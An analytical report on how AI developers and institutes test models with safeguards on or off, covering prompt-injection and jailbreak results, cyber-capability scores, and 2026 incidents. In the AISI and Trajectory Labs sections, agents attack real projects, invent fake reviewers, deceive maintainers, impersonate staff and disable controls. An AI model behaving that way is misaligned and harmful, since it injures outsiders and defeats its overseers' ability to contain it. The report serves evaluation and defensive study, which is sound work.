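Some better evidence that graphical agents remain a weak point comes from a Gray Swan benchmark that includes coding, computer use and other tools. Most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on it was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The result covers one small model, but it doesn't depend on comparing separately built tests.

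### What each half of a pair is good for

Anthropic runs probes by default in most of its own agent products, but a company that uses Claude through the API may have to supply its own defences against prompt injection. For such a company, Opus 5's attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards is a better starting point than the 0% with them, although the company's own setup will also change the rate.

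The company also can't assume that a filter would help its model as much as Anthropic's safeguards help Opus 4.8. In the May browser test, safeguards reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by about 98%, but only from 50.7% to 23.6% against Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.9% to 2.4% against Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was more resistant than Opus 4.8 without safeguards but less resistant with them. The safeguards' effect may vary because the probes depend on each model's internal activity and because some models respond to a warning better than others.

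The result with safeguards covers only Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, in auto mode. The July browser test compared Opus 5 in this configuration with Opus 5 running in Cowork with no safeguards. Cowork always uses probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic left this intermediate setting out of the test because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. For a Cowork user who has auto mode off, the attack success rate is presumably between 0% and 3.70%.

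Developers also have to balance safeguards against usefulness, since a filter that blocked every web page would stop every attack but make the agent useless for browsing. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from one to three out of 389, but the updated version was faster and raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. Three in 389 is still low, and users may be more likely to leave a safeguard on if it rarely interrupts them. A reader who saw only the attack rates would not know why the company accepted a slight increase.

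The result without safeguards shows how much depends on them, though it isn't the worst case for an attacker who can only send emails. With auto mode on, no attack in the browser succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. If attackers learned to evade auto mode completely, about 1% of these attempts would succeed against Sonnet 5 and 30% against Mythos 5. A developer planning to rely on auto mode would therefore have much more reason to test auto mode itself with Mythos 5 than with Sonnet 5.

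Comparing results with safeguards on and off also lets readers check a developer's summary of them. Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on the coding and graphical tests, but the system card states that applying safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". The browser results support this claim, since Opus 4.8 had the lower rate with safeguards on, but the coding and graphical results do not. With safeguards and extended thinking on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was still about five times that of Opus 4.7 in coding (2.09% against 0.43%) and about eight times in the graphical test (5.11% against 0.61%). Anthropic acknowledges a slight regression in coding and says it prefers the new balance between robustness and false alarms.

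Human attackers worked on Opus 4.8 directly only once, in a one-week competition that Gray Swan hosted before the release. It covered 12 scenarios and paid prizes for successful attacks. Anthropic entered its models without the additional product protections, so the competition produced no matching figure for the product. Getting one would require letting attackers practise with the safeguards on. An attack designed to fool the model alone may contain features that a probe easily detects, and an attacker who never faces the probe has no reason to remove them, though a small change could be enough.

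Publications on newer models contain less information about complete products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test. It also states that the company tested coding and computer use agents without the additional production safeguards. According to Help Net Security, most of the prompt injection tests of Haiku 5.5 also excluded these safeguards. These results can help companies choose a model, but they don't estimate the risk to users of Anthropic's own products.

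### A gain in hacking ability that safeguards hid

Safeguards can also hide a change in what a model can do. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 on four cybersecurity tests, this time with the user as the possible wrongdoer. The relevant safeguards are classifiers that block requests for work such as developing software exploits.

With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on three of the four tests. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, it succeeded on the first try in 78.8% of cases, up from 73.1%. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of 250 trials, up from 1.2%. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards exploits for the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it averaged 5.45 points out of 16, up from 3.66. On the fourth test, where a model has to find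 new vulnerabilities without hints about where to look, the two models were about equal.

With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 solved only 1.0% of the CyberGym tasks, while Opus 4.7 solved 7.1%. Neither model made any scoreable progress in the Firefox test. A tester who examined only the shipped versions would have missed the gain in ability, and might even have concluded that Opus 4.8, the newer model, was worse at hacking.

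The results with safeguards on apply to an ordinary customer who asks openly for an exploit. But Anthropic exempts some security professionals who apply for an exemption, and they get more of the model's underlying ability, as would anyone who stole the model or found a reliable way past the classifiers. CyberGym poses its tasks openly, so the 1.0% result does not measure how well the safeguards would resist deliberate attempts to get around them. Expert attackers build their own tooling, so safeguards tested only against simple prompting look stronger than they are.

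Results with safeguards on also depend on the developer's policy about what to block, which can change between releases. With Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels, because defenders need them, but continued to block such searches in compiled programs. A rise in some scores with safeguards on could therefore reflect the new policy as well as a more capable model.

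Testing a model without safeguards helps a developer decide how strict its safeguards need to be. A pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 somewhat less restrictive cyber safeguards than its other recent models, which lets users do more defensive work with it. If Anthropic had tested both models only behind classifiers that blocked most of the tasks, both could have scored close to zero, and it would have had little basis for treating them differently.

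## What permissive tests reveal about unrequested behaviour

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to find out what a malicious user could get from it. In 2026, agents in several such tests also did harmful things nobody had asked for. The testers had told the agents to break into simulated systems, and some went on to attack real people and companies. Customers' agents normally run with protections these agents lacked, so it is hard to tell from the tests how likely the same behaviour is in ordinary use.

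### The AISI incident

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two of these ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

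On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then reviewed the transcripts and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

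Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent at a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target may install. The agent proposed such code to a real open-source project, apparently believing that the project was connected to its task. It invented people to vouch for the code, pressured the project's maintainer, sent harmful files and messages to real people, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

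Sol did less. According to OpenAI (2026), it used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

### How much the setup explains

AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour. No agent could have reached the open-source project without internet access, and the classifiers might have stopped the attempt. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope.

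The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour with faulty and correct prompts would show how much the fault contributed, but AISI's post doesn't give them.

Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, a blog post with the same title as AISI's, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled classifiers. But he was surprised that AISI had no network sandbox around the agents. This is a persuasive criticism of AISI's precautions. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol did so 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI concedes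 that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Willison's two conditions don't fully explain what the agents did, because they applied in all 122 runs and AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10. The five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took none in 44 runs. Switching off a classifier removes an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why an agent would invent a fake reviewer. Something about Mythos 5 itself probably contributed. AISI says it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

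### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8.2%), but this rate depends on how it divided the runs among the models. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none. The overall rate would have been about 3.4% if each of the seven models had received the same number of runs and misbehaved at these rates, and 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5.

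The runs also influenced one another, which makes them weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Sol's token came from another developer's agent, so Sol might have stayed within its scope if AISI had tested it alone.

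The results also do not show that the five models that did nothing wrong would keep behaving well, because those models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

Even a precise rate for this setup would not apply to ordinary use. Few customers ask an agent to break into a network, and the developer's classifiers would normally intervene if they did. AISI says these models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. This configuration would therefore contribute almost nothing to an average of harm weighted by use.

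The incident shows that an agent can deceive people without being told to. A Mythos 5 agent spent about a day and a half trying to get malicious code accepted, and deceived real people along the way. Developers therefore can't rely on the model's training alone to keep it within its task when other protections are missing. This matters most where agents have broad access and few filters, and AISI says such harm could arise in internal research and other privileged settings. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

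### Other tests that reached outsiders

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, but agents in other tests got out without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but guardrails meant to stop attackers hindered the analysis, according to Axios, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

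In other tests, Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for OpenAI, connected models to the internet by mistake while telling them they had no access. One model broke into a real website because the site's domain name matched that of the fictional target.

Anthropic has disclosed four similar incidents, covering seven runs of tests built by one outside partner. In each, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth incident, from January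 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that the internet was part of a simulation. It now attributes Mythos 5's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, after researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript with the evidence edited to make the surroundings look more real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that it thought it was in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well outside one.

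Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Those percentages apply to a task designed to have no legitimate solution. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks without knowing it, such as asking an email assistant to find a contract that nobody sent, but they have not told the assistant to attack anything.

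### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

After these incidents, AISI built a test in which an agent could attempt a supply-chain attack without reaching any real person. The agent faces a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts failed to solve, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models generate every tool response, so the websites, code and developers the agent encounters are all fictional.

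AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The published results look inconsistent because they come from two comparisons. OpenAI's system card of 3 September compares Astra's results under different instructions, while the results AISI published on 28 September compare Astra with older models.

| Comparison | Model | Instructions about the internet | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
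| Different instructions | Astra | Not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| Different instructions | Astra | Explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Different models | Astra | Apparently not ruled out | 29.2% |
| Different models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently not ruled out | 6.3% |
| Different models | GPT-5.5 | Apparently not ruled out | None |

Help Net Security reports that AISI compared the models with the cyber classifiers switched off and counted completed supply-chain attacks, but it doesn't give the number of runs. Sol's 6.3% can't come from 500 runs, since 31 attacks would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The comparison therefore probably used a separate and perhaps much smaller set of runs.

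That doesn't explain why Astra's rate was 29.2% in one comparison and 12.0% in the other. The system card describes the behaviour it counted more loosely, as a range of malicious actions that included supply-chain attacks. A looser count should have given a higher rate, but the rate was lower. AISI may have used different scenarios or instructions that were more likely to provoke an attack. The two sets of results shouldn't be combined. They support the claim that clearer instructions reduced attacks from 12.0% to 0.4%, but not from 29.2% to 0.4%, because the 29.2% comes from the other comparison.

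The change of wording still cut the attack rate thirtyfold. This suggests that AISI's silence about internet use may have mattered in July, although Astra was not among the models in the incident. The new wording did not eliminate the behaviour, and two attacks in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate above 1%.

Astra asked for permission before it acted (81% of the time, according to OpenAI), while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A user could have refused, so some of the simulated attacks might not have happened in an interactive product. But users approve most requests, as the figures for Claude Code show, and nobody reads the requests when an agent runs overnight.

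AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the victims are fictional, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation when it was attacking real systems.

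### OpenAI's scope test

The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's test. For some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, the company planted a second copy of the secret text in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no authority to attack. Stealing the copy takes real effort but is easier than solving the assigned problem. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

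Sol's rate on this test is 55.4% in the system card, at its maximum reasoning effort. The announcement's 48.2% is supposed to be the highest score at any effort, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the test or of the model. According to a 22 September entry in the card's change log, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests, but it's unclear from the entry whether this was one of them. Astra's rate is 0% in both sources. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so in nearly all the rest it failed and left the planted copy alone.

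Astra looks much better than Sol here but much worse in AISI's simulations, and a difference in skill may be one reason. AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, which are difficult, and Sol may have failed at some that it began. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill is unlikely to be the only reason. The forbidden routes also differ between the tests. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and what Astra learned may apply more readily to a suspicious server beside its target than to a long campaign of deception on the internet.

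Awareness of the test could also have pushed the results in opposite directions. In OpenAI's test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and an agent that suspects it is being checked for cheating has a reason to behave. In AISI's simulation, an agent that suspects the developers are fictional may see less reason to hold back. Neither test shows that this happened, but a permissive setup doesn't necessarily bring out a model's worst behaviour.

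OpenAI cautions that its test covers only two planted services and that the 0% doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary. Another of its tests supports this caution. When an error or a content policy blocked a low-stakes office task, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. This test also excluded system-level safeguards, and OpenAI thinks many of them would probably have stopped the attempts.

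### Does the behaviour survive product safeguards?

Repeating each test with the product's safeguards on would directly show their effect. OpenAI did this with adversarial workplace tasks, in which an agent could make an unauthorised purchase or leak data without being asked to. On these tasks, the confirmation policy that users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for approval, cut Sol's rate of such outcomes by more than half, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

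Anthropic instead checked which of its safeguards would have caught its real incidents. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. This method uses fixed transcripts, so it cannot show whether a blocked agent would try something else. Sol did so in 5% of runs when OpenAI tested how it reacted to a refused action.

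The result for the cyber classifiers also provides little evidence about more innocent tasks, because Anthropic's models were working on a hacking exercise, the kind of activity these classifiers look for. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because users don't instruct Claude to conduct cyberattacks. A test of another company's model casts some doubt on whether that reasoning holds generally.

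In October 2026, Trajectory Labs asked agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to retrieve the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems did not exist. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but nobody told them to hack anything or impersonate anyone. Press accounts of the company's report say the safeguards built into the model's API were on.

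On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and private test records, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy access point and a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site.

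The test was closer to a shipped setup than AISI's. Argon had been released a week earlier, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent*, and a customer could presumably have given it the same task through the same API. If the accounts are right, API safeguards alone did not reliably keep the agents from attacking a real organisation. But Trajectory Labs chose the impossible goal, the insistent prompt and the number of agents, so the test does not represent typical use. A finished Google product might also have had more protections.

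It is also unclear which safeguards were active. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's statement that monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. If these monitors covered the test, they failed to stop the agents for hours; otherwise, the test shows less about Google's full set of protections. Epoch AI relies on Trajectory Labs for the claim that the agents ran on Gemini and has not independently verified it.

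The number of requests doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour either. It averages about 900 per agent, but a few agents could have sent most of them, and Epoch AI's decoy gave the agents something to send requests to. A later part of the test, in an environment cut off from the internet, does give a rate, though a very imprecise one. In all three completed runs, agents disabled a mock control that blocked their connection, which is still compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

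### Making the tests safe for outsiders

Any permissive test that can reach the internet is also a deployment, and the people it might harm have not agreed to take part. The tester removes the filters that would protect them and may also give the agent a goal that it can't reach honestly. Trajectory Labs kept the filters but relied on them too much. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that the company admitted this, and also that it had not asked for Epoch AI's consent before the first experiments. The company suspended its tests on 2 November and now advises other researchers to use fully isolated environments for tests of misaligned behaviour, even when the model is already public and the task has nothing to do with hacking.

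AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Its designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and plans an independent review by METR. In an update on 1 October, AISI described the security changes made so far and said that work remained.

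These controls may make a worst-case test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look up documentation, so an agent without internet access may do worse than the attacker would. An artificial network also gives the model more evidence that it is in a simulation. AISI hopes that finer controls will preserve enough realism, for instance by letting an agent download a tool but not post messages to strangers.

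A later AISI test shows that AI agents can get strong results even in an isolated environment. In December 2026, the institute reported testing models on a hardened simulated company network, with safeguards disabled and no internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and Sol never did.

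Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this test also had a configuration error, a router fault in the simulated network that gave the models better access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The scores may therefore overstate what the models could do from outside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. But because the models had no internet access, the error affected only the accuracy of the result.

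## What developers have chosen in their published assessments

Developers face the same choices as AISI when they test their own models, and they face them repeatedly because one system card has to support many claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether a planted email could take it over, among dozens of other questions, and the setup changes from one test to the next. In 2026, developers mostly removed safeguards when they tested for dangerous capabilities, but they also removed them for many tests of everyday safety, where a reader might expect them to be kept.

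### Dangerous capabilities

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its capability levels as those at which a model could pose a severe risk "without additional mitigations". This definition assumes that safeguards are removed but does not specify the scaffold or the budget. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and assesses the safeguards against misuse separately. Anthropic has published hacking results with safeguards both off and on, and Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 only with them off.

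OpenAI's method depends on the capability level it is testing for. For the High level in biology, OpenAI tested a version of Astra that still refuses some questions, then corrected the scores by counting each refusal as a right answer. On three of the four tests, the correction didn't move Astra across the threshold. The fourth test had 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. The correction raised Astra's score on it from 63.3% (38 questions) to 90% (54 questions). SecureBio, which ran its own biology tests on Astra, leaves out refused questions instead. On OpenAI's test, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold, but in a closer case the result could depend on which one is used.

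Counting refusals as right answers is cautious because it may credit a model with answers it could not have given. It also makes a model look more dangerous when its developer trains it to refuse more. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's corrected scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

For the Critical level in biology, which covers helping experts create new threats, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, with refusals removed. It scored slightly higher than ordinary Astra at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42, with a threshold of 0.75) and slightly lower at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60). Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee the highest score, and OpenAI reports whichever result is closer to the threshold.

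OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient model in the family, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. The table of Luna's scores doesn't show whether they include the correction for refusals. OpenAI notes elsewhere in the card that Luna may refuse more broadly, even when a request is legitimate, which could lower its uncorrected scores without it being any less capable. Luna was also weaker than the other models in the family at hacking, so OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, but the published biology scores are weak evidence for it.

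OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity partly because of tests in which its experts asked the model to break into a browser and an operating system. The experts used the standard Codex scaffold but gave Astra the highest reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 subagents. They could supervise for safety but not contribute ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

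This test combined a shipped scaffold with a budget that few customers would use. A better scaffold might have achieved more, but OpenAI didn't need one to classify Astra, because a result above the threshold is sufficient even if it is only a lower bound. However, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical based on automated tests, and that classification could be wrong if the tests under-elicited the models.

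### The exploit results in "Path to Astra"

OpenAI announced Astra's classification two days before the launch, in a post that also contained striking exploit results. According to a note in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), those results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue gives approved security professionals access with looser restrictions on cyber work.

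According to OpenAI's system card, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. A reader who assumes the announcement's results describe the ordinary product will therefore greatly overestimate what a customer can do with it. A reader worried about a stolen copy of Astra could underestimate what it can do, because Daybreak Blue still blocks a lot. Even with this access, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of requests in a test of unrestricted cyber work.

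The most prominent result in the announcement is Astra's perfect score on the 41 known flaws in ExploitBench. Each flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts takes complete control, so the score describes an attacker who can retry. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the material in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. On 20 flaws disclosed more recently, Astra took control in 31.5% of cases. The two tests use different measures, but the gap suggests that 100% overstates how well Astra handles flaws it has never seen.

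OpenAI had good reasons to test with Daybreak Blue. Its threshold concerns what the model can do, approved professionals get this access, and a criminal could take over one of their accounts. Results from the default product would not have shown most of the ability. The choice also helps OpenAI sell Astra to security teams, who want to know how well it can hack. But OpenAI also had some reason to hope for a lower score, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

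The note mentions only Astra's results, although the announcement compares them with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was tested with its default safeguards on, the comparison would exaggerate Astra's progress. It seems unlikely that they were on, at least in similar tests in the system card. In those tests, Sol developed working exploits for 30.3% of the challenges on another benchmark, which it could hardly have done with safeguards that let it complete only 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

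The announcement also reports that Sol tried to get the planted secret in 56% of runs of OpenAI's scope test, close to the 55.4% in the main text of the system card. The card's September appendix, which uses a slightly updated version of the test, gives 59.6%. In the announcement's version of the test, the safeguards ran in "observation-only mode", which presumably means they could detect the behaviour but not block it. A test in this mode could show how many attempts the safeguards would have stopped, but the announcement doesn't give that number.

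Reports by outside testers can also omit details of the configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its "Testing Configuration" section describes the three sets of challenges but not the scaffold, the token budget or the state of OpenAI's safeguards. Irregular does disclose that it disabled the browser's content sandbox, so one of Astra's exploits would not have fully compromised a browser with ordinary settings. The increase from 34 to 86 is useful evidence of progress if both models had the same setup, but the absolute numbers are harder to apply to any particular attacker.

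### Misuse and everyday safety

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect its products. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, and Sol refused 59.0%. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology requests, and Sol refused 5.8%.

These comparisons favour Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past GPT models, and chose prompts that were difficult for the earlier ones, including Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but its size depends on how the company built the test. The system card warns that the older models' scores don't represent real traffic. *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5% and 59% figures without this warning.

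OpenAI also tested the complete product against jailbreaks, with attackers who knew more than any outsider could. Its own red team could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards. Four private companies learned which layer had blocked each attempt. The companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden work a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model. The internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The test kept the shipped safeguards but assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, so it was neither a representative test nor one with safeguards removed.

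SecureBio used different configurations to support different claims. It switched off the production classifiers to measure what Astra knew about biology, then tested a safeguarded configuration to see what it would refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

The configuration is harder to predict in tests of everyday safety. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" use difficult conversations from real products, but the company runs them without system-level safeguards. Its tests of whether a model lies about its work omit a standard prompt that OpenAI includes in its products to prevent such lies. Its tests for users under 18, however, keep the protections for teenagers on.

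OpenAI argues that a model's underlying behaviour should be acceptable before any safeguards are added. This is a reasonable standard, since filters can fail and some vary between products. But testing the bare model also tends to overstate the improvement users will notice from a new one. In adversarial workplace tasks, OpenAI reported that Astra's rate of harmful outcomes was 82% lower than Sol's when neither had the default confirmation policy, but only about 63% lower when both had it.

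Google's safeguards for Argon include three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site. The layers analyse the request and its context, use components inside the model to look for disguised attacks, and monitor the model's reasoning. The shorter model card gives less information about how well the model withstood attack. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Google's safety documents, quotes Google's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers can't interpret that result without knowing the threshold and whether the safeguards were on.

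### Prompt injection

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had reported results for four surfaces: tool use, coding, graphical desktops and browsers. OpenAI had reported results for one surface, the connectors that link a model to outside services. Google had reported no results for any surface, and Meta had tested a set of guardrails rather than a model.

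VentureBeat also found that the published numbers used incompatible scales. OpenAI's robustness score, where higher is better, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, this small drop means that successful attacks rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI's test used only known attacks, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model.

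The finding about Google concerns the documents for its Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) had already publicly described its defences against injected instructions and recommended testing them with more challenging, adaptive attacks, but Google's later model cards didn't tell customers how often injected instructions succeeded.

The count for OpenAI was out of date by October. OpenAI dropped the connectors test from Astra's system card because recent models had almost stopped failing it. The company now uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan also tried 1,810 attacks on coding, tool-use and graphical agents. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The headline rate combines all three surfaces, so a company that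 only wants a coding agent can't find the rate for its own use.

OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. It isn't clear whether these safeguards were filters around the model or protections trained into it, or whether Sol had the same ones. If only Astra had filters, they could explain part of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI doesn't say whether safeguards were enabled in the test with GPT-Red.

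A later addition to the card better reflects how a finished product performs. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle tasks such as email, much like the email assistant. In each of 100 test runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. GPT-Red had information about the dot's tools and the rules for when the dot must ask the user. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with a successful attack could still be as high as 3%.

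Human red-teamers found weaknesses that the automated attacker had missed. OpenAI changed the rules on confirmation in response, but acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. It considers them acceptable because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. OpenAI gives no success rate for the human attackers. Testing the agent that customers will use is the right way to find out how it behaves, but a reader who saw only the automated attacker's result of zero would get too favourable an impression.

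Google now has a figure as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, set out the company's approach to safety on 13 October. Punto Informatico reports that Argon followed injected instructions in only 0.7% of cases in tests, but doesn't give the surface, the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards. These details could change how Argon compares with its rivals. If 0.7% is the success rate of a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is

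1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁵ ≈ 10%.

This chance is slightly above Astra's 8.5%, although 0.7% looks far lower. It would be smaller if some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The two companies probably also used different attacks, so the figures can't show which model is safer.

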